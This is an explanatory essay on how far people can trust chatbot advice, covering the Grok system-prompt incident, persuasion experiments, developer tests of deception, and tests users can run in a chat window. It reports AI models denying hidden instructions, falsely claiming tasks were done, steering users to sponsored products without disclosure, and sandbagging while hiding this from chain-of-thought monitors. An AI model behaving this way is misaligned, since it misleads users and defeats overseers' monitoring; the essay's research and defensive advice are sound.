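In May 2025, people who asked Grok ordinary questions began getting replies about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, which answers questions publicly on X, the social network he also owns. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes how a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics and got one of these replies. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes how someone asked Grok to confirm another player's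 salary and got a discussion of murders of white farmers and a controversial anti-apartheid song.

The replies stopped within a few hours, and someone deleted many of them. After ignoring reporters' questions for more than a day, xAI posted an explanation, which Gizmodo quotes. The company said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which xAI said violated its policies and values.

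If the person who made the change wanted readers to believe the claim, this was manipulation. Few people would take Grok's word about South Africa after learning that someone at xAI had ordered it to give that answer. People found out because the clumsy change also affected replies about unrelated subjects, such as baseball, and users complained. If the instruction had affected only questions about South Africa, the replies would have looked like Grok's normal answer on that subject.

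xAI's explanation blames an insider who broke the rules. Outsiders can't verify this, because an instruction approved by the company's management would have produced the same replies. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had explained an incident in February in the same way. Either the company failed to secure its system prompt after the first incident, or its explanation was incomplete. Grok also questioned the historical consensus on how many people died in the Holocaust, and xAI had not clarified whether the May change caused that too. Even with the replies in public view and reporters asking questions, nobody outside the company could settle the cause.

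The case also shows that a chatbot's denial is weak evidence. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the broadcaster CNBC got Grok to repeat the strange replies, then asked whether anyone had programmed it to promote the theory. Grok denied it and said its purpose was to give factual, helpful and safe responses. The denial is hard to reconcile with xAI's account of the instruction.

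Afterwards, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts and promised extra checks to stop employees from changing them without a review. Publishing the prompts makes a secret change riskier for whoever makes it, since anyone can compare the published text with the chatbot's behaviour. But users still have to trust that the published prompt is the one Grok is using, and the prompt would not reveal a change made through training.

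### How well chatbots persuade

A manipulator who gains control of a chatbot's instructions still has to change people's minds. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how well AI does this in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model that argued for it, and then rated it again. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and the researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

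| Who argued for the proposal | Average shift compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| The best workers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| Returning debaters, after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The human debaters included four world champions. They chose the proposals themselves and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing, and the top performers won up to £1,000. For the coaching, they could talk to the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Even so, the most persuasive debater moved people by an estimated 9.9 points.

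The AI's advantage came largely from how much it wrote. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted the change in opinion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

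An earlier study led by Hackenburg, published in *Science* in 2025, found that changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less truthful. The new results suggest how that can happen. If readers respond to the number of claims and can't tell which are false, a model can become more persuasive by adding claims even when some of them are wrong. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up, with a correlation of 0.05. False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot. The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy is not inevitable, since some models in the new study were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate.

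In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and one with Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. AI can therefore change what people do as well as what they tell a researcher, at least when little money is at stake.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is reassuring for politics, where a voter may have months to reconsider, but it doesn't help someone who asks whether their symptoms can wait until tomorrow and acts on the answer that night. A chatbot also has to persuade the patient with two prescriptions only once, since a doctor may keep renewing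 whichever drug the patient starts with.

The experiments tested arguments about public policy on paid volunteers, who read them for about 15 minutes. A patient may be harder to persuade because the decision matters more to them, or easier because they came to the chatbot for advice and don't expect it to argue for one side. The participants also knew that they were reading an argument, whereas 37 claims in favour of drug A would look like thoroughness in a medical answer.

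### Deception by the model itself

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it misleads people. Many of these tests deliberately provoke bad behaviour, so their results can't show how often a model deceives or harms ordinary users.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on coding tasks likely to elicit false claims that work was finished or checked. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol made such claims four times as often as Astra. In another test, the models got a question that needed a web search, but the search tool was unavailable. Sol failed to disclose this ten times as often as Astra.

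A patient could run into the same problem. If a chatbot can't search the web but answers as though it had, its comparison of two drugs may look current even though it comes entirely from old training text. Missing links to sources would be a clue, but only to a reader who expected them. Training that rewards work for looking complete would be enough to produce this behaviour, so it is more like sycophancy than a plan to influence which drug the patient takes.

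OpenAI warns that it chose the coding tasks to elicit dishonesty and doesn't expect the same rates in normal use. It also ran these tests without the standard instructions that discourage such behaviour in its products. The ratios alone don't show how common the problem is, since Sol's rate would be four times Astra's whether the rates were 40% and 10% or 0.4% and 0.1%. The improvement was smaller in a broader comparison that covered more than deception. When OpenAI simulated Astra's use on its employees' coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is a reason not to expect every improvement in a specialised test to carry over to ordinary use.

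Better test results are also less reassuring if a model can hide what it is doing. OpenAI uses monitors to read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over this text than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When pushed to evade the monitors, Astra could sandbag, or deliberately do badly on tests, without being caught. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, quotes OpenAI's admission that it probably couldn't catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly. It also quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI and is "very worried" that Astra is already sandbagging on safety-related tasks it doesn't like.

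His worry deserves attention because of his job, but it isn't a finding. OpenAI's evidence comes mostly from tests in which researchers told the model to evade them. It shows that Astra can hide poor performance when asked, but not that it chooses to. That is a reason to trust good test results less, but it adds little to the case that Astra deceives patients.

Anthropic's findings require similar caution. Its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) claims the best results of any model so far on the company's automated behaviour audit, but says the model "still has limits". Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, reports that the audit covered roughly 2,000 scenarios. An audit of that size would probably miss harmful behaviour that occurred in one of every 10,000 scenarios.

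Anthropic also rates the risk that its models will cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. In its assessment of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised this rating from "very low" to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain, and it kept the rating at "low" for Opus 5.5. The rating covers catastrophes, so it is little help in judging whether a chatbot has slanted a comparison of two drugs. Such assessments also go out of date quickly. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) was already reviewing the next Claude models in November, seven weeks after the release of Opus 5.5.

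A model could in principle also be secretly loyal to a person or organisation, and its ordinary answers would not reveal this. But the documented cases of manipulation all began with people who planted content or wrote instructions. On current evidence, someone seeking advice has more reason to worry about such people than about a model with plans of its own.

### Who is worth manipulating?

Manipulation aimed at one ordinary user is probably rare, because it takes a lot of work for little gain. A marketer who wanted this patient to take drug A would have to know who the patient was, which chatbot they used and roughly when they would ask, and then get the planted text to them alone, all for one prescription. With less effort, the marketer could write a page that reaches everyone who asks about the drug.

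This reasoning is weaker for people whose decisions are worth a lot to someone else, such as a judge, a company director or a patient whose relatives expect to inherit. It also fails when the manipulator knows the user. A controlling partner who can unlock the patient's phone could alter what the chatbot remembers about the patient without any technical skill, and wouldn't be doing it for money. In a legal dispute, the opponent already knows the user's name and email address and has a reason to spend time manipulating them.

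For everyone else, the more plausible danger is a small shift in the advice given to many people. Suppose a million people a year ask a chatbot to choose between drug A and drug B, and planted pages raise the share who are told to take drug A from 50% to 51%. That changes the advice for 10,000 people. If the pages cost $50,000 to write and maintain, the marketer pays $5 per person, which may be less than the profit on one month's tablets. These figures are invented, but one percentage point is much smaller than the 12.6-point shift that a drug advert produced in the Mount Sinai study.

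Each patient in this example can correctly conclude that the pages probably didn't change their advice, since the chance that they did is only 1%. But the campaign still succeeds, so the low risk to each patient doesn't justify providers or regulators ignoring the problem.

Even a patient who found one of the planted pages among the chatbot's sources would have good evidence only that someone had tried to manipulate the chatbot, not that the attempt had changed their recommendation. Of the million patients, 990,000 would have received the same recommendation without the pages.

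An insider who rewrites a system prompt can reach even more people with almost no extra effort per person. The main deterrent is the risk of discovery, which grows with the number of people affected if the change is noticeable. The Grok instruction lasted only hours because it affected so many unrelated conversations. Someone who wanted a change to last would make it small and confine it to one subject.

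### Why noticing nothing proves little

People who have never noticed a chatbot manipulating them can take reassurance from that only if they would probably have noticed. In the book experiment, 14.6% of the people whose chatbot had been told to hide its persuasion reported any steering. Suppose a patient thinks there is a 10% chance that someone has steered their chatbot's answer. If they would notice steering 14.6% of the time, and would never think they had noticed it when there was none, noticing nothing should lower their estimate only to about 9%.

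Noticing nothing isn't evidence of manipulation either. A patient who thinks it is, because a good manipulator would leave no trace, has made a worse mistake than the person who felt safe. Noticing nothing should still lower the 10% a little. A suspicion that started low, as it should for manipulation aimed at one ordinary person, stays low.

Known cases are a poor guide to how easily people notice manipulation, because undiscovered cases are not on record. Of the cases described here, only Grok's was discovered because users noticed strange answers. A researcher staged the deodorant recommendation, and Microsoft found the memory instructions by examining links. If most successful manipulation looks like normal advice, the known cases will mostly be the clumsy ones, and users will overestimate their ability to spot the rest.

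A lack of complaints from many users is sometimes much better evidence than a lack of complaints from one. Suppose a change as crude as Grok's reached 100,000 people, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of complaining in public. We would expect about 100 complaints, and the chance of seeing none would be practically zero. So if nobody has complained that a chatbot brings up drug A in conversations about baseball, it almost certainly doesn't. But a chatbot that recommends a suitable drug slightly too often gives patients nothing to complain about, so a lack of complaints is no better evidence when it has a million patients than when it has one.

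## Tests a user can run in the chat window

A patient who sees nothing odd in a chatbot's comparison of two drugs can still test it for faults. Seven tests need only the chat window. In most of them, the user changes one thing, such as the wording of the question or the model that answers it, and compares the replies. An answer fails a test if the test reveals a problem and passes if it doesn't. A failure is stronger evidence than a pass, and a pass is evidence only against the causes of error that the test could have exposed.

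### Asking again in a new chat

The simplest test is to copy the question into a new chat, with stored memory switched off, and compare the conclusions. The chat has to be new because a model processes the earlier conversation, including its first answer, along with each new message. Only differences in meaning count. "It may make you sleepy" means the same as "drowsiness is possible", but "drowsiness is common" contradicts "drowsiness is rare".

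This test is a good way to expose confabulation. If an invented answer comes out differently 40% of the time, one repeat has a 40% chance of exposing it, and three repeats have a 78% chance.

Researchers have automated the same idea. Kuhn and colleagues introduced a measure called semantic entropy in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues used it in *Nature* in 2024 to detect hallucinations. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, describe how it works. A program asks the model the same question several times, sorts the answers into groups by meaning, and calculates:

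semantic entropy = −Σ p × log p

In this formula, p is the share of answers in a group, and Σ means adding up over all the groups. Suppose that six of ten answers call drowsiness common, three call it rare and one denies it. With natural logarithms, the entropy is about 0.90. It would be zero if all ten answers had the same meaning and 2.30 if each had a different one.

A chatbot that wrongly denied drowsiness ten times out of ten would therefore score zero, the same as one that was right every time. Such stable errors are common. Pawar and colleagues at the bank BNY tried the method on seven sets of questions. Depending on the set, models gave answers that all had the same meaning on 39% to 99% of the questions they got wrong.

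Each method's score was the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer got a higher uncertainty value than a randomly chosen right one. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. With GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.51 on four of the seven sets and about 0.62 on the other three.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) separates errors that vary when a question is repeated from self-consistent errors, where 15 further answers all had the same meaning as the first. Across four open models, semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones, which is sometimes worse than chance. In the two model families compared by size, larger models made far fewer errors that varied but about as many self-consistent ones. Asking again may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining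 mistakes as models grow.

The training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot may be part of the cause. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 22,267 factual questions to five open models before and after that training. They counted an error as confident if the model gave its own words an average probability of at least 95%. The training made such errors 10 to 35 times as common. When the researchers asked again ten times, 68.4% of the confident errors recurred as the same invented answer. Semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.78 before the training, but only 0.51 after it. These were small models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the leading chatbots may behave differently, although the results for GPT-5.4 suggest that the problem isn't confined to small models.

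*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how far a user can trust an answer that a model keeps repeating. People in a graduate computing course asked models in the GPT-4.1 family hard science questions with four options, 50 times each. On 77% of the questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 40 times out of 50, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Its most frequent answer was wrong on 52% of all the questions, so answers repeated at least 40 times were only slightly more likely to be right than its most frequent answers overall.

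The questions were meant to be difficult, some of the official answers may be wrong, and GPT-4.1 is now an old model. In a small follow-up with newer Claude models, Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong on 42% of the questions overall and on 36% of those where it mostly repeated the same answer. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the figures were 37% and 20%, so repetition was a considerably stronger sign of a correct answer for Sonnet than for Opus.

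If the chatbot changes its conclusion, the patient should suspect a confabulation and shouldn't act on the detail that changed. (The provider may also have sent the second question to a different model.) If the conclusion stays the same, confabulation becomes less likely, but the outdated article, the provider's rule and the planted page all remain possible.

### Hiding one's own view and reversing the question

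A user who writes "I'm probably just tired, can this wait?" reveals the answer they are hoping for, and a sycophantic model may supply it. To test for this, the user can ask again in a new chat without hinting at an answer. A stronger test is to reverse the hint. A patient choosing between two drugs could write "my sister did well on drug A" in one chat and "my sister did well on drug B" in another, and see whether the recommendation changes to match.

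The user should remove only opinions, hopes and guesses from the question. It still has to include the symptoms, when they began, and any other illnesses and medicines, because without these details the chatbot may give advice that doesn't fit the patient.

Details about money that don't affect the question are also worth removing. In an experiment in *Just Ask for a Table*, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, acted as a travel assistant for a site with sponsors and could recommend either a sponsored flight or one on a comparable schedule that cost about half as much. When the site earned a 1% commission, the model recommended the sponsored flight to 15% of customers with $500 and to 93% of those with $200,000. Raising the commission to 20% changed the rates by at most 7 percentage points. A customer who had not mentioned their savings might have received better advice.

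However, leaving a view out of the question may not hide it from the chatbot. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models questions with two defensible sides, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. The user's preference appeared either in the user's message or in emails, notes, a profile or browsing history that a software tool had fetched. In every condition, 43% to 58% of the answers the researchers counted took the user's side.

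That figure will include some answers that took the user's side by chance, so it isn't the share of answers that the preference changed. The researchers did leave out cases in which the same model had already taken a side without knowing the preference. The rates were about as high when the preference came from fetched documents as when it was in the user's message, so anyone who runs this test should switch off memory and disconnect email and files.

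The order of the options can also change a chatbot's answer. Ding shuffled the four options in 48 of the science questions and asked each version 50 times. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%. With so few questions, chance could explain part of the fall. But GPT-4.1-mini's most frequent answer stayed the same in content across every order on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. A patient who has asked "drug A or drug B?" can also ask "drug B or drug A?" to see whether the chatbot still recommends the same drug.

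A single pair of replies can differ by chance, so it helps to ask each version two or three times before comparing them. If the advice changes with the hint or the order, something other than the medical facts affects it. If the advice stays the same, the hint probably didn't produce it. But a chatbot instructed to recommend drug A would also pass, since it would recommend drug A to both patients, whatever their sisters took.

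### Asking for a table of every option

A recommendation in prose can describe one product at length and the others only briefly. To counter this, the user can ask for a neutral table of all the options before the chatbot recommends anything. *Just Ask for a Table* tested this request and three others on the choice between the two flights, adding each one to the customer's message. None was longer than about thirty tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads.

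| What the customer added | Sponsored flight recommended, ten open models | Sponsored flight recommended, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

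When the customer asked for a table, nine of the twelve models never recommended the sponsored flight in 100 attempts. Two did so once, and IBM's small Granite model did so eight times. The request also worked better than anything the researchers tried on the company's side. Rewriting GPT-4o's system prompt to put the customer first cut its rate of sponsored recommendations from 45% to 26%, while the customer's request for a table cut it to zero.

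But the request not only asked for a table, it also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, which was never the sponsored one. The price rule alone produced most of the reduction. A patient choosing between two drugs has no such rule, because drug A may be better for weight and drug B for alertness. The patient can approximate one by telling the chatbot what matters most, for example "I drive to work, so I want to avoid drowsiness".

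The models in the experiment were also given correct prices and times. A chatbot comparing medicines may have to fill in the table from what it learned in training, and an outdated side-effect figure can look as neat there as a correct one. The table can also leave things out, so the patient should name the columns, including side effects, interactions and cost, and ask for rows for treatments the doctor didn't mention and for no treatment at all. The table might then include physiotherapy, unless a rule excludes it.

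*Just Ask for a Table* makes an exception for harmful products. In another of its experiments, a user described being in financial distress, and the system prompt told the model to promote three payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high interest. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted such loans in all 200 conversations, and the ten open models did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers measured promotion by counting certain words, so a reply that warned against payday loans would count as promoting them. They checked 30 replies and put the rate of this error below 2%. Thirty replies are too few to support that estimate, but even a 10% error rate would leave the result much the same.

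The researchers did not test the table in that experiment. They argue that it wouldn't help, because people in distress can't compare offers. That is plausible for someone who needs money by the evening and sees a table of three payday lenders. A table that also listed free debt advice might help, but nobody has measured whether it does.

A recommendation fails this test if it changes when the chatbot compares the options side by side in a table, or if the table shows an advantage of the other option that the original answer left out. The cause could be a sponsor's instruction, a web page planted to influence the chatbot, or one-sided training text. If the recommendation passes, it is less likely to rest on a one-sided presentation, but the entries in the table may still be false.

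### Asking another provider's model

A user who consults a second chatbot should ask it the original question in the same words. Pasting in the first chatbot's answer and asking whether it is right gives the second one a hint. The second chatbot should also come from a different provider. The brand name may not show who made the model, because firms can offer another company's model under their own name.

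Agreement between two models would be excellent evidence if their errors were independent. Suppose each model is wrong on 10% of multiple-choice questions that have one right and three wrong options. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on about 10 questions in 1,000, and they pick the same wrong option on about 3 of those. If instead the second model errs on half of the questions the first gets wrong, and they then pick the same wrong option 60% of the time, they agree on a wrong answer for about 30 questions in 1,000.

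| Per 1,000 questions | Independent errors | Linked errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 850 |
| Only one right | 180 | 100 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 6.7 | 20 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 3.3 | 30 |
| Chance that a shared answer is wrong | 0.4% | 3.4% |

The last row is the number of shared wrong answers divided by the number of all shared answers, which for linked errors is 30 ÷ 880, or 3.4%. Agreement still usefully reduces the risk of error from 10% to 3.4%, but a user who assumed the errors were independent would underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of about eight.

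*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the one-third expected by chance. On a second set of questions, most with ten options, pairs from 349 models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This suggests that two leading chatbots from different companies are less independent than one might expect.

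More recent models show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but a user couldn't tell which one from the vote.

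A user who had picked one of the 15 chatbots at random would probably have done better by asking the others too and taking the majority answer. The models averaged about 75%, and the majority vote beat 11 of them. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help, which is true for someone who already knows which model is best.

Different models can also make the same confident error. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of the science questions. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10 of 14 questions, about twice the rate expected by chance. All four models were wrong on six questions, although the official answers to some of those may have been faulty.

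Agreement between two models may be more reassuring on questions without set options. Tan and colleagues took questions on which one open model, Qwen2.5-14B, kept repeating the same error and put them to Llama3.1-70B, from another company. Llama made the same error on only 9.6% of them. A model that writes its own answer can be wrong in many more ways, so two models are less likely to give the same wrong answer. If the second model in the worked example shared only 9.6% of the first one's errors, an answer they agreed on would have about a 1% risk of being wrong.

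A second model can be useful even if it is weaker than the first. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) trained a program to detect errors as well as possible from one model's repeated answers, and found that existing methods already came close to that limit. Adding answers from another model raised the limit, in some cases even when the other model was weaker. The models they tested are now old, but the reasoning still applies, since a second model with different training can give a different answer where the first would repeat its error.

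In the example with linked errors, disagreement between the two models raises the chance that the first answer is wrong from 10% to 58%, but the second answer is just as likely to be wrong. When the choice is between two suitable drugs, disagreement may only mean that both are reasonable.

Asking another provider's chatbot can also expose an influence specific to one provider, such as a rule against naming doses or an instruction to favour drug A. It is much less likely to expose a planted page, which both chatbots may find in a search, or a misconception that both models learned from the same old articles.

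### Asking for sources

The user can ask which document supports a claim, then open the document and look for the sentence that makes the claim. Asking for a particular kind of source, such as the official leaflet or the text of the law, is better than asking for "a source", which might be a marketer's page.

A reference does little to support an answer until someone opens it. Manrique and colleagues also asked their models, which had no web access, for written answers that named the relevant article or ruling. Only about half of the laws and rulings the models cited were correct, and the rest were wrong for the question or didn't exist. A layperson would have had trouble noticing the errors, because answers that looked relevant were not more reliable. Across the 15 models, those whose answers kept closest to the question tended to be less correct, with a rank correlation of −0.46 (−1 would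 mean exactly opposite rankings).

Chatbots that search the web should invent fewer references, since they can link to pages they have just retrieved, but a link to a real page doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Manrique and colleagues cite work by Magesh and colleagues on commercial legal research tools in the United States. Those tools retrieve documents before they answer, and they were still wrong between 17% and 33% of the time.

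A reference fails if the document doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim. In that case the chatbot made up the reference or misread it, but the claim may still be true. For example, the chatbot may give the right rule but the wrong article number. The claim itself fails if a reliable source contradicts it, as the leaflet might contradict a claim about drowsiness.

A reference passes if the chatbot's claim appears on the cited page, but the patient still has to rely on whoever wrote that page. An official leaflet is good evidence about side effects. An unsigned article praising drug A is the kind of thing a marketer would plant. Three websites with the same wording should count as one source.

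### Reading the displayed reasoning

Some chatbots show the model's chain of thought, or a summary of it, along with the answer. The user can open it and look for things that shouldn't affect the advice, such as a sponsor, a guess about what the user wants to hear, or a rule about what to leave out.

Opening an assistant's reasoning occasionally reveals what its answer conceals. In one experiment in *Just Ask for a Table*, customers asked to book a particular flight, and another model judged whether the assistant disclosed its sponsorship when it suggested a different one. At first the judge found almost no concealment, because it read the assistants' reasoning and counted a heading quoted there from the system prompt, "Sponsoring Partners", as disclosure. Once the researchers removed the reasoning, they found that the ten open models had failed to disclose the sponsorship clearly in 72%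 of the answers that brought up a sponsored flight. A customer who had opened the reasoning could have seen the heading.

Reasoning that mentions no such influence is less informative. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) added hints to 498 multiple-choice questions and tested 12 open models. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. For hints about the user's opinion, the average was 53.9%.

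Suppose a patient thinks there is a 10% chance that something improper influenced the answer, and the reasoning mentions no such influence. The patient's estimate should fall to about 1% if the model's reasoning mentions such influences 89.9% of the time when they occur, but only to about 6% if it mentions them 39.7% of the time. The patient usually can't know this rate, and it may be different for a sponsor's instruction than for a hint in a quiz.

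Gema and colleagues checked whether a model's reasoning went beyond mentioning the user's preference and stated that the model was fitting its answer to it. In all 15 models, such statements were rarer when the preference came from fetched documents than when it was in the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also had GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, read the conversations and look for answers that followed the preference. Seeing the reasoning detectably helped it only when the preference was in the user's message. A patient reading the same reasoning is unlikely to do better. The same problem probably applies to planted pages, since those also reach the model through a tool.

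*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that such findings judge displayed reasoning too harshly, because reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. It also warns that a model may mention a hint only when checking its finished answer, so a mention doesn't always show that the hint had any influence. Both points seem right, and Gema and colleagues accept that their own measure doesn't test whether the reasoning produced the answer. But neither point helps someone find out about a sponsor. Reasoning that lists only the merits of drug A may faithfully record how the model reached its recommendation and still give the patient no idea that an instruction prompted it.

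A suspicious line in the reasoning is a good reason to distrust the advice and run another test. Finding nothing suspicious is only weak evidence that the advice can be trusted, and weaker still if the chatbot has searched the web or read the user's files.

### Asking the chatbot whether it is biased

The user can ask the model whether anyone has paid for a recommendation or told it which products to favour. A denial is nearly worthless as evidence, as Grok's was, and the model may invent an admission. An admission deserves more attention if it includes something the user can check, such as the name of a partner company.

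Asking "are you sure?" is no more reliable. Huang and colleagues tried five ways to reduce confident errors in an already trained model, including adding a warning to the prompt and asking the model to correct itself in a second turn. None removed more than about 8% of the confident errors, though all kept at least 97% of the correct answers. Repeated self-correction also turned some right answers into wrong ones. A patient who challenges a correct warning about drowsiness could therefore lead the chatbot to withdraw it.

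Ding asked GPT-4.1-mini to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. On 50 science questions, these ratings had a rank correlation of 0.21 with correctness, compared with 0.31 for how often the model repeated its answer. Fifty questions are too few to show which signal is better, but neither is strong enough to rely on.

Asking models to be candid has also had mixed effects. Gema and colleagues told their models to state where relevant information came from. This narrowed the gap between the two routes in seven of the 15 models. In the Qwen 3.5 family, however, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became less open about preferences in the user's message. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 percentage points.

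Telling the chatbot what to do seems more useful than asking what it has done. In the flight experiment, asking the open models to disregard any instruction to favour sponsors cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 3.7%. A patient can add a similar sentence to their question in a new chat and see whether the chatbot still recommends drug A. If the recommendation changes, and the difference persists when the patient repeats the question with and without the sentence, that is much better evidence of a hidden instruction than anything the chatbot says about itself.

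### The tests side by side

"Pass" in this table means that the test found no problem.

| Test | What it can expose | What a fail means | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again in a new chat | Confabulation | The detail that changed is unreliable | Stable errors, rules, sponsorship, planted pages |
| Hide or reverse one's view, or swap the order | Sycophancy, sensitivity to wording | Something other than the facts affects the advice | Any influence that always favours the same answer |
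| Ask for a table of every option | Sponsored or one-sided recommendations | The prose favoured one option | False entries, missing rows, harmful products |
| Ask another provider's model | One model's errors, one provider's rules or sponsors | At least one answer is wrong, or several are acceptable | Errors and planted pages that both models share |
| Ask for sources and open them | Invented references, false claims | The claim has lost its support, or the source contradicts it | Whether the source itself is honest and current |
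| Read the displayed reasoning | Sponsors, rules or guesses about the user | The advice may rest on something improper | Influences the reasoning doesn't mention, especially from tools |
| Ask whether it is biased | Occasionally a detail that can be checked | A reason to look for outside evidence | Almost everything |

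## Deciding whether to act

Someone who has run every test in the chat window still has to decide whether to go to hospital. The danger depends first on the symptoms and who has them, which the tests don't measure. Most evening headaches are harmless, but one that came on within seconds is much more likely to be a bleed around the brain, whatever a chatbot writes. The person should therefore estimate the danger using a source outside the chat, then consider how much the chatbot's answer should change that estimate.

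In an invented example, a chatbot says "it can wait" to 70% of people who have no emergency and, wrongly, to 10% of people who have one. Among 1,000 people whose symptoms carry a 2% chance of an emergency, it would reassure 2 of the 20 who have one and 686 of the 980 who don't. About 0.3% of the people it reassured would then have an emergency. If the symptoms carried a 10% chance, it would reassure 10 of the 100 who have an emergency and 630 of the 900 who don't, so about 1.6% of the people it reassured would have one. The chatbot's reassurance is therefore more than five times as likely to be wrong in the second group.

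Outside evidence about the prior probability can come from a health service's list of warning signs, a nurse on an advice line or the person's own medical history. A nurse doesn't rely on the chatbot's training text, hidden instructions or search results, so the nurse is less likely to make the same mistake as the chatbot.

### Five kinds of evidence about an adviser

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in *Experts* (2001) how a layperson who knows too little to settle a question alone can choose between two experts who disagree about it. He listed five possible sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties, the experts' interests, and their track records. He was writing about human experts, and each source is weaker when the adviser is a chatbot.

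Most steps in an expert's argument are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a layperson can't tell whether they are true. But if the layperson sees one expert rebut every objection and the other never manage to, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a much poorer sign, because a well-coached witness can give them too. A chatbot replies quickly and smoothly on every subject, and it can write a rebuttal to a good objection as easily as to a bad one. Its arguments are most useful when they contain something the user can check, such as a claim about what the leaflet lists.

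Agreement from other experts seems stronger, but Goldman describes a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word. His proof uses likelihood ratios:

weight of two agreeing advisers = R₁ × R₂

R₁ is the probability that the first adviser makes the claim if it is true, divided by the probability that they make it if it is false. R₂ is the same ratio for the second adviser's agreement, given that the first has made the claim. A blind follower agrees whether or not the claim is true, so R₂ is 1 and the agreement adds no evidence. The same holds for someone who repeats only 40% of the first adviser's claims, if that share is the same for true claims and false ones.

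In the earlier example of two chatbots with linked errors, the second gives the same answer as the first about 94% of the time when the first is right and 30% of the time when the first is wrong. R₂ is therefore about 3.1, so the second chatbot does not blindly follow the first. If their errors were independent, R₂ would be 27.

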